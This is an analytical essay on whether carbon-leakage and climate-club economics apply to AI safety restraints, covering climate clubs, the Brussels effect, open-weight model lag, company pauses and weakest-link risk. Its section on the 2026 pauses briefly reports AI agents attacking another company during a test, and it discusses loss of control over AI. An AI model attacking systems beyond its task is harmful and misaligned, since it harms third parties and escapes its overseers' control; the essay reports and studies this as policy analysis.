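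Nordhaus built C-DICE, a model of 15 regions, to test the idea. Each region weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the climate damage it avoids and its gains or losses from tariffs. He ran the model for 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, looking for stable clubs, in which no region or group of regions would gain by changing its decision to join or stay out.

| Club's carbon price | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariffs and participation |
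|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | About 2% to 3% brings in every region |
| $25 | 18% | About 2% to 3% brings in every region |
| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring in every region |

In Nordhaus's model, no region joined the coalition at any carbon price when there was no tariff. Even when he started the model with a coalition of the industrialised countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, which did not penalise countries for staying out, the coalition always broke up.

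One of his examples breaks down the United States' incentive to join the club. The carbon price is $25, the tariff is 4%, and the other high-income countries have joined.

| Billions of dollars a year | US joins | US stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club without tariffs, but $44.1 billion better off inside with them. Much of that gain comes from tariffs on the remaining non-members, and that part disappears as they join. Once everyone else is in, only the threat of paying the tariff keeps a country from leaving. Nordhaus estimates that at a 2% tariff, leaving would cost the United States $10 billion, only slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

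A higher carbon price can remove the advantage of joining the club. The tariff costs a non-member the same whatever carbon price the club requires, while the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the price. At a carbon price of $100, most governments prefer to pay the tariff. With moderate tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower when the club requires $100 than when it requires $50.

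One objection is that governments do not decide by adding up national income, and may refuse to join because of ideology or a powerful coal industry. Nordhaus leaves such motives out and presents his results as an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal. But governments do accept costly limits on their own policies in return for access to other markets, as they must to join the WTO.

### Who starts the club

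Nordhaus assumed that non-members would not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allow retaliation and use tougher penalties. In their model, each member sets the border taxes that benefit it most, which come to about 17% for a typical product, import and export taxes combined. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour then look for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

| Founding members | Highest carbon price | Cut in world emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
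|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

Even with the EU as the only founder, the club cuts emissions by about twice as much as national carbon taxes and border taxes combined. It grows through trade ties. If the EU and the United States start it, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they sell a lot to the founders, and Australia and India join last. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries.

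Who founds the club therefore matters more than the exact tariff. With the United States withdrawing from the Paris Agreement again, the EU would probably have to start without it. Its club could demand a carbon price of only $36 a tonne, well below the EU's current price of about €82. Bourany (2024) describes a similar trade-off, in which a small club can have high carbon taxes but can't cut global emissions enough. A wider club also has less leakage.

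### Checking compliance

Barrett doubts that governments could work out the emissions behind every traded product, since identical goods can be produced with very different emissions. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had a similar problem. They banned trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products containing them. They also intended to ban trade in products made with the chemicals but not containing them, but experts decided that this was not feasible, and the treaty's members never adopted it.

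The EU's default values partly solve the problem of measuring products' emissions, because they give clean producers a reason to supply the evidence. A climate club avoids this problem, because its members only have to check whether a country has the required carbon price. But even that takes some judgement, and the club would need rules like the EU's for governments that refund the carbon price.

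### Serving the market separately

Resource shuffling lets steelmakers avoid much of a border carbon adjustment, but not a uniform tariff, because the tariff applies to every product from their country. Whether it lets producers avoid an exclusion depends on whether making everything to the strict standard is cheaper than making two versions.

The law professor Anu Bradford studies when EU rules spread abroad because firms find it worthwhile to follow them everywhere, which she calls the Brussels effect. According to Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, a summary of her work, the rules spread through market mechanisms, without an international agreement or the threat of sanctions. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, sets out the conditions for this:

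- **Market size.** Foreign firms must find the market too valuable to give up.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules. In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford stresses that a state has to choose to build this capacity, because it does not follow from having a large market.
- **Strict rules.** If another large market has a stricter rule, firms that want a single product will follow that one instead.
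- **Inelastic targets.** The people or things that the rule covers can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can go to another financial centre.
- **Non-divisibility.** For legal, technical or economic reasons, it costs firms more to follow different rules in different markets than to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

The EU has a large market, strict carbon rules and the capacity to enforce them. But firms can sell their low-carbon goods in the EU and their high-carbon goods elsewhere, a practice called resource shuffling, so they have less reason to follow the EU's rules everywhere.

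### Comply, split or leave

A hypothetical refrigerator maker shows how these conditions interact. It makes a million refrigerators a year and sells 300,000 of them in a market that is about to ban models below a certain standard. It earns €40 on each, so that market is worth €12 million a year to the company. Meeting the standard adds €8 to the cost of each refrigerator, and customers will not pay extra for it. Running a second product line costs €7 million a year.

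If the firm upgrades all its refrigerators, it pays €8 million. If it upgrades only those for the regulated market, it pays €2.4 million plus €7 million for the second line, or €9.4 million in total. If it leaves that market, it loses its €12 million profit there. It therefore complies everywhere and keeps €4 million of that profit.

| Case | Value of the market | Cost of complying everywhere | Cost of two lines | Best choice |
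|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | €12m | €8m | €9.4m | Comply everywhere |
| Second line costs only €2m | €12m | €8m | €4.4m | Split |
| Standard adds €14 per refrigerator | €12m | €14m | €11.2m | Split |
| Standard adds €20 per refrigerator | €12m | €20m | €13m | Leave |
| Only 100,000 sales in the market | €4m | €8m | €7.8m | Leave |
| Standard adds €14, and a second market of the same size adopts it | €24m | €14m | €15.4m | Comply everywhere |

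With the original market and a second production line costing €7 million, the firm complies everywhere as long as the standard adds less than €10 per refrigerator. Between €10 and about €16.70, it complies only for refrigerators sold in the regulated market, and above that it leaves that market. Beyond €10, a stricter standard therefore doesn't improve refrigerators sold elsewhere, though it can still improve those sold in the regulated market. The regulator can then gain more influence abroad by persuading a second market to adopt the rule than by tightening it.

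The value of access also depends on the firm's alternatives. The €12 million figure holds only if the firm can't sell those 300,000 refrigerators anywhere else. If it could sell them in another country for a profit of €25 each, access would be worth only €15 per refrigerator, or €4.5 million, and the firm would leave under the original standard. A large market's sales figures therefore overstate its leverage if sellers can easily find other customers.

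If a firm leaves the market, the regulator has still protected its own consumers from bad refrigerators, although they may have less choice and pay more. But it has lost its influence over how the firm makes refrigerators for everyone else, so the firm's exit is a failure if the regulator wanted to change that too.

### Making the threat credible

A country that restricts trade usually hurts itself too, because its consumers pay more and its exporters may face retaliation. Barrett warns that punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe. Few governments would believe a threat to cut off all trade with China over carbon, but a very small tariff would not change China's policy.

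Nordhaus proposes a tariff low enough to benefit the countries that impose it. When a large buyer taxes imports, foreign sellers lower their prices to keep some of their sales, so they bear part of the tax. In his C-DICE model, an additional 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises American national income by 0.1%. This gain makes the threat of a tariff credible, but it can disappear if other countries retaliate with their own tariffs.

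Leakage usually discourages a country from acting alone, but Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that worry about leakage made the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members credible, because it gave members good reason to enforce the ban. If they had kept trading with non-members, production of ozone-depleting chemicals could have moved to those countries and undone the members' efforts.

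The treaty also changed the incentives for exporters. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the treaty limited each member's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and sold 30 to a non-member. Its consumption counted as 70 tonnes under the old rule and 100 under the new one. The country therefore had a reason to persuade its customers' governments to join.

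By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. When Russia later threatened not to comply, an implicit threat to restrict its trade also worked.

It's hard to say how much of this success was due to the trade ban, because countries had several other reasons to join. Ozone depletion harmed all of them, and replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the damage avoided. DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Developing countries received money and ten extra years to comply.

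Carbon is harder to isolate because almost all production emits some. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would have to cover a large part of world trade, which would make it less credible. Barrett therefore recommends separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. He and others again called for narrow, binding agreements modeled on the Montreal Protocol in Project Syndicate in January 2024.

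### Retaliation and protectionism

Nordhaus's club needs a change in trade law, because a uniform tariff on non-members would break current rules. Nordhaus wants governments to amend those rules to allow the tariff and prohibit retaliation, but countries that expect to be targets have little reason to agree. He also warns that the danger to the trading system is serious and that governments should accept it only if the climate benefits are clear and large enough.

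In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, the club survives retaliation by governments that use only the border taxes that serve their economic interests. But real governments also respond to public anger, and may keep a tariff even when it hurts their own economy.

A threat is easier to accept when the target has agreed to the rules behind it. Barrett cites the steel tariffs the United States imposed in 2002. After the WTO ruled against them, the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. The United States had accepted the WTO's authority by joining it, but a country outside a climate club has made no such commitment and may see the club's tariffs as an attack. Barrett thinks blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement might only start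 a trade war.

Countries that impose tariffs can profit from them, so it is also reasonable to suspect protectionism. In Nordhaus's example of the United States, the gain from tariffs is about three times the cost of cutting emissions. A member in that position might prefer that others stay out, and could set conditions they cannot meet. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's club avoids this by choosing a carbon price that every country will accept, so no country pays the penalty. Outsiders could judge a real club by whether its own firms meet the same conditions and whether the tariff ends once a country complies.

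A review of Bradford's book on the Brussels effect, published by the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that the EU makes strict rules without weighing costs and benefits as American regulators do, and then exports them through the market. Foreign customers may then pay for rules that no one they elected had a say in. This objection is strongest when firms follow the rules everywhere, which is the result supporters of conditional access hope for.

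### Poorer countries

Poorer countries often have the least power to refuse. In Nordhaus's model, South Africa loses under many versions of the club because its economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, so it must pay for either expensive emissions cuts or the tariff. Across all the versions with a tariff, in 12% of cases a region ends up worse off than it would be without a club. Nordhaus would exempt low-income countries until they reach middle income.

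Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, countries that want the benefit but leave others to pay for it. A poor country that damages the environment may have little interest in paying to protect it because it has more urgent needs. Threatening such a country may reduce its emissions, but that does not make the result fair. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by covering developing countries' compliance costs through a fund, to which richer countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. *Climate Clubs and Carbon Border Adjustments*, a summary of Lashkaripour's research, also describes redistribution as a way to keep countries in the agreement when carbon pricing erodes their gains from trade.

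Nordhaus worries that such payments could break up the club. Suppose three countries gain 300 units by cooperating and agree to take 100 each. Two of them can then propose a deal that gives them 110 each and leaves the third with 80, and any other division is open to the same challenge. The Montreal fund left less room for such bargaining because it paid compliance costs and used the United Nations' existing scale to decide what each rich country owed. A climate fund would have to be far larger. Barrett argues that even under the Montreal Protocol, the harder problem was making sure rich countries paid.

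## Whether AI development would move to unconstrained developers

AI leakage happens when a restraint on some developers causes others, whom it doesn't bind, to do more risky AI development. They could be foreign companies or, if the restraint is one company's promise or a public shareholder's vote, rivals in the same city.

Nobody appears to have measured an AI leakage rate. In a typical warning, United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* suggests that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer rules, but it gives no example of one that has. The evidence is mostly companies' warnings, legal arguments and benchmark scores, and it is much better for some leakage channels than for others.

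### Moving the company abroad

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites two warnings from AI companies. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if its regulations went too far. Because OpenAI is American, this was mainly a threat to stop selling in Europe. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but its complaint was about energy supply. Neither company moved its research to escape a safety rule.

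Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American government could easily stop a frontier AI developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, from leaving. To escape American control, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its trained models. The president can block most of this without Congress. AI chips fall under export controls, which apply even when a company ships its own chips abroad. An emergency powers law also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreign interests if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

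Smuggling wouldn't be enough to move a frontier company's chips abroad. According to Redwood Research, smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier company would need to move millions. A company that left its chips behind would lose most of its computing power, its American investors and its access to any bank that does business in the United States. Chip manufacturers would also hesitate to supply it, because they depend on American equipment and software. Staff could still leave as individuals, but they probably wouldn't remember enough to compete.

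This is a strong argument that a whole company is unlikely to leave suddenly. It also fits the evidence on heavy industry, where companies rarely move existing plants. The argument relies partly on political will, but a government that cared enough about AI to restrain it would probably also care about keeping its developers.

The argument is weaker for work that moves gradually. A developer can build its next data centre abroad, or rent computing power there for one training run, without moving its head office. Redwood Research expects a gradual exit to meet resistance too, but one foreign data centre would cause much less outcry than a famous company's departure. A Biden administration rule required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but it no longer applies.

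In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies renting out computing power should keep records of large training runs and refuse customers who break the rules. They warned that AI work might move to places with less oversight unless several countries adopted the scheme.

Smaller countries have less power to keep a company, because it can more easily do without their banks and data centres. American states have even less, since export controls do not stop a developer from moving from California to Texas. Similarly, nothing stopped power generation from shifting across state lines when some states priced carbon. Identical rules everywhere would remove the reason to move, but governments want different things from AI. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects this tension to push like-minded countries towards shared rules, but sees strong national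 interests as an obstacle even to that.

### Customers, capital and chips

Customers can leave a restrained developer more easily than the developer can leave its country. In the steel example, the €50 shipping cost gave the home mill some protection, but an AI model has practically no transport cost. A business that has built its software to work with several models can switch quickly. Switching takes more work for businesses that have built one company's model into their products.

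Some customers are already switching to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the head of the software company Kong, who says use of these models has surged because flagship models are too expensive. Mozilla's technology chief says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. These customers are switching because of price and would do so without any safety restraint, so this is not leakage.

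However, a restraint could speed up the shift. Customers who still pay for the most expensive models do so mostly because those models are better, and a developer that stops improving its models gradually loses that advantage.

When a company that has paused development loses sales, risky development elsewhere does not necessarily increase. If a bank replaces the company's model with an open-weight one and runs it on its own computers, the open-weight developer may earn nothing from the switch and so have no more money for its next model. If the bank instead subscribes to another frontier developer's service, its payments help fund that developer's research.

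Investors could also move their money, though money that leaves a restrained American developer would probably go to an American rival. According to figures Abiri cites, private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, so a tenth of the American money would have more than doubled the Chinese total. But the US government already restricts some technology investment abroad, and American investors have other AI companies to choose from at home.

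The closest counterpart to leakage through fuel prices is leakage through the market for computing power. If a restrained developer orders fewer chips or rents less data centre capacity, other developers can get more computing power or pay less for it. But a company that halts a training run may keep its chips and use them to serve customers, which frees no capacity for rivals. Export controls also limit how many of the freed chips can reach China, so this channel, too, would mostly benefit other developers in countries that can buy the best chips.

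### How far the followers trail

The strongest argument that AI leakage could be negative is that less advanced developers learn from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes three ways for companies with little computing power to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training their models on the outputs of the leaders' models (usually called distillation).

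Followers can copy AI advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Distillation may help followers even more. Epoch AI estimates, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation could let a follower approach the leaders' broad capabilities with several times less computing power. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from its Claude models.

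These methods mainly help a follower catch up. It would need its own innovations to overtake the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power will innovate faster, since experiments also need computing power and many of the most notable advances came from the companies that had most of it.

Most measurements of the followers' lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can run. Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three months in its earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

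This method favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. The difference in scores between open-weight and closed models averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

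The real gap may be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers optimise for the public ones, and leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests could overstate the gap if outside testers run open-weight models through services that degrade their performance.

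Hacking ability is a more direct measure of risk than an average of benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

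AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3.

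These lags measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' current level. The two are equal if the lag stays constant. But if the leaders stop, the followers may lose a source of help, so the past lag may be a poor guide to how long they would take to catch up.

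### A six-month pause

Suppose the leading developers pause for six months and the followers start four months behind. The table measures progress in months of normal development from the leaders' position when the pause begins, so the followers start at −4. It treats each group as a single developer and counts all progress as risky.

| Position after six months | Leaders | Followers | Leakage rate |
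|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 | 2 | – |
| Pause, followers depend on the leaders | 0 | 0 | −33% |
| Pause, followers do not depend on the leaders | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Pause, followers speed up by a quarter | 0 | 3.5 | 25% |

If the followers depend on the leaders, they catch up after four months and then have nothing new to copy. By the end of the pause they have made two months' less progress than they otherwise would have, while the leaders have made six months' less, so the leakage rate is −2 ÷ 6, or −33%. The effect grows after the leaders restart, because the four-month lag leaves the followers with nothing new to copy until month ten. By then they are six months behind where they would have been, so the leakage rate is −100% and the pause has delayed both groups equally.

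If the followers do not depend on the leaders, they overtake the leaders and are two months ahead when the pause ends. That might alarm a government or the leaders' shareholders, but the leakage rate is zero, because the followers are where they would have been without the pause. The world's most advanced model is four months less advanced than it would have been. Losing the lead is therefore separate from leakage, just as losing steel sales is separate from leaking emissions.

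Leakage is positive only if the pause makes the followers speed up. They might do so if they gained customers, staff, money or chips from the leaders. To make the world's most advanced model as capable as it would have been without a pause, they would have to make ten months of progress in six.

Chinese developers probably depend partly on the leaders. They have produced important methods of their own, and some spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they wouldn't stop when they caught up. But they would have to replace whatever they had been learning from the leaders. If they continued at half speed after month four, they would end the pause one month ahead, and leakage would be −17%.

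If the lag were seven months, as in the higher estimates for hacking, the followers would still be a month behind at the end of the pause under either assumption.

The form of the restraint also affects how much the followers learn. If a company pauses training but keeps selling its current models, its rivals can still distil from them. Withholding its best model while continuing to train makes distillation harder, but the company's own risky development continues.

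### Rivals in the same country

The four-month lag applies to open-weight followers, and many unconstrained developers are not that far behind. In Epoch AI's data from the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between about 155 and 159, with overlapping margins of error. If a restraint binds only one of these companies, the others have little catching up to do. They also depend on it less for ideas than a follower would, so negative leakage is less likely.

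A public owner could cause this kind of internal leakage. Suppose a government owns a large stake in developer A and none in developer B, which is based in the same country. The government persuades A's other shareholders to cancel a training run it considers too dangerous. A had rented 100,000 chips for the run, and the cloud company now rents 60,000 of them to B for a similar one. If B could not have obtained those chips otherwise and A does not use other chips instead, the leakage rate is 60%, measured in computing power. Export controls would not apply, because no company has moved and no chips have crossed a border.

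A could also move the training run to a subsidiary or partner company where the government has no vote, much as regulated firms in China's pilot carbon markets shifted emissions to sister firms.

Owning a stake also gives the government a reason to drop the restraint. If A loses customers to B, the public's shares lose value, and ministers may have to explain why they are damaging a company that taxpayers partly own. A small stake may not be enough to impose a restraint at all. Redwood Research mentions the US government's purchase of 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but 10% would not win a contested shareholder vote by itself.

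A government can avoid most of this leakage by passing a law that binds every developer in the country, or by buying stakes in all of them and voting the same way in each. If it can do neither, it should expect more leakage from binding one domestic company than from binding all of them, because that company's domestic rivals are close to it in ability and draw on the same staff, investors and data centres.

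Exemptions can leave similar gaps. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House scheme reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but reportedly does not cover open-weight ones. Many carbon markets also exempt small plants, but an exempt AI model can be very capable.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Fear of leakage can also end a restraint before any work has moved. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version no longer included the pledge to pause.

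GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the simplest form of the leakage argument, although Anthropic did not estimate how much work would move. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

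Other developers have made their restraint depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. Semafor reports that the head of Google DeepMind, like the head of Anthropic, suggested that no single company could slow down without government involvement.

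Governments reason the same way. Abiri describes how President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI safety order in 2025, saying its requirements threatened American technological leadership. In 2023, China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, and some scholars attribute such leniency partly to competition with the United States. American officials have also rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore it.

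A leakage rate cannot capture this effect, because it measures what happens after a restraint has taken effect. Suppose a developer's pause would prevent 100 units of risky work but lead rivals to do 30 more. If the developer cancels the pause because of those 30 units, it gives up a net reduction of 70.

Making a commitment conditional on rivals can also support restraint, if the company promises to act when they do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match it. But admitting evaluators burdens a company much less than slowing down. Neither company promised to slow down alone,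 and Meta's chief executive implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the second half of 2026. These pauses might seem to offer a natural experiment, since rivals should have sped up if leakage is large.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then reported that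 OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model.

The August pauses were too short to show much. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points on Epoch AI's index between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so two weeks of normal progress is worth about half a point. The margin of error for a single model can be over 10 points wide, so the index could not have shown a two-week gain by a rival because of a pause.

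The pauses also lacked a clean comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic paused during overlapping periods, so neither case shows how an unrestrained leader would have behaved. The hacking incidents that led to the pauses may also have made other developers more cautious. Rivals released new models that autumn, but they had probably planned them months earlier. Customers and investors had little reason to leave over an interruption they expected to end soon. Nobody outside the companies can see how much computing power each moved between projects.

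The pauses show that a developer may stop some work without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic did so only six months after it dropped its general pledge to pause. The pauses provide very little evidence about a restraint that lasts a year, or one that a government imposes on a company that wants to continue.

A better test would need one leading developer to be restrained for a long time while similar developers were not. Researchers could then check whether the others hired more of its staff, rented more chips or released better models than their earlier progress would predict. They would also have to separate the effects of the restraint and ordinary competition, as studies of carbon leakage separate the effects of carbon costs from those of wages and energy prices.

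### The case against the leakage argument

Abiri rejects the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this idea depends on three premises: that a temporary lead becomes a lasting one, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer despite the risks of rushing.

He disputes the first premise by citing evidence that leads disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The MMLU result may exaggerate the convergence, because leading models were already close to the maximum score and had little room to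 pull ahead. Epoch AI's later figures also show a persistent lag of several months.

A short lead weakens the case for sacrificing safety to extend it, but it does not show that leakage is small. That depends on why followers are close behind. A pause also slows followers who copy the leaders, but a long one lets followers who do excellent research of their own take the lead. Abiri mentions openly published models and researchers who change employers, which help followers copy, but also DeepSeek's efficient training methods, which suggest more independence.

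Abiri's objection to the second premise is more useful for judging a particular restraint. He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, which resembles Porter's argument about environmental rules. Even if that is too optimistic, many safety measures cost far less than a pause. A requirement to protect a model from theft, or to test it for a few weeks before release, gives customers and investors little reason to leave, while a six-month ban on training gives them much more. The leakage argument is therefore much stronger against long pauses by one company than against safety rules in general. Companies that use it against both should have to show how much development work each rule would move elsewhere.

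The third premise leaves out how the leaders' progress speeds up their followers. If followers copy a dangerous capability within four to seven months, when a developer rushes to build it first, its rivals also get it sooner. AISI points out that once an open-weight model with such a capability is public, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies. A leader that holds back may then delay the capability everywhere, but only if its rivals would not have developed it independently at about the same time.

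## Why AI risk does not add up like tonnes of carbon

The examples of AI leakage so far were measured in months of progress or rented chips, as if every month or chip were equally dangerous whoever used it. This kind of counting works for carbon because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same harm wherever a plant emits it. Tonnes can also be added and subtracted, so the cut in emissions at home minus the rise abroad gives the policy's whole effect on the atmosphere.

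A leakage rate is informative only if both of these things are true. If a foreign tonne did three times the harm of a domestic one, a policy with a leakage rate of 40% would leave the world worse off.

Equally capable AI models can pose different risks. One developer may test a model for weeks, guard it against theft and shut it down if it misbehaves. Another may train an equally capable model and publish its parameters the next day. Some steel mills also emit far more carbon per tonne of steel than others, but economists account for this by counting tonnes of carbon instead of tonnes of steel. Nobody has found an equivalent quantity to count for AI.

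Some AI harms grow with use, and these fit the carbon model well. Suppose a rule makes one company's model refuse to write scam messages, which stops 100,000 of them a day, and scammers then send 30,000 more a day with a rival's model. The leakage rate is 30%, which means the same thing as it would for carbon. The same is true of fake videos, automated spam and the electricity that data centres use. People who worry about catastrophes are usually concerned about other harms.

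### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of individual contributions. It can equal the smallest contribution, as with a sea wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch, or the largest, as when one country's rocket diverts an asteroid for everyone. Barrett sorts global public goods in the same way.

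Suppose three participants contribute 2, 5 and 8 units of effort. If only the total matters, the result is 15. Under the weakest-link rule it is 2, and under the best-shot rule it is 8. If the middle participant raises its effort from 5 to 7, the total rises by 2, but the other two results don't change.

| Problem | What mainly determines the outcome |
|---|---|
| Climate change | Everyone's emissions added together |
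| Everyday AI misuse, such as fraud | Total use |
| AI misuse that requires a rare ability, such as designing a weapon | The least guarded model that is capable enough |
| Loss of control over AI | The least careful of the developers with very capable models |
| Safety research | The best result, if other developers adopt it |

An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that is good enough and will answer the request. If four developers block such requests and a fifth does not, making the fifth stricter could help a lot, while making the other four stricter does little.

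Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it. One such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns that developers who ignore safety may reach superintelligence first, because unsafe AI is faster and easier to build. Most of those programmes were probably far from the frontier, and a careless developer with a weak model poses little threat. But the risk depends on the number of capable developers as well as on how careless the worst of them is, because each additional one adds another chance of an accident.

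Safety research is closer to the asteroid case. If one team finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use it. But the benefit depends on the team publishing its method and on others paying to apply it, so a best-shot research problem can become a weakest-link problem when developers have to adopt the method.

These differences also affect who makes an effort. In laboratory experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found, as theory predicts, that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort. That is mildly encouraging for loss of control, but a developer that expects a rival to be careless gains little safety from its own caution, which costs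 money. With safety research, by contrast, each developer can wait for another to do it.

### Two developers

In this invented example, developers A and B each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The two chances are independent, so knowing whether A causes one doesn't change the probability that B will.

Combined risk = 1 − (1 − A's risk) × (1 − B's risk)

With both at 4%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84%. A restraint then cuts A's risk to 2%.

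| | A's risk | B's risk | Combined risk | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 4% | 4% | 7.84% | – |
| B does not respond | 2% | 4% | 5.92% | 0% |
| B takes slightly more risk | 2% | 5% | 6.90% | 51% |
| B takes much more risk | 2% | 7% | 8.86% | 153% |

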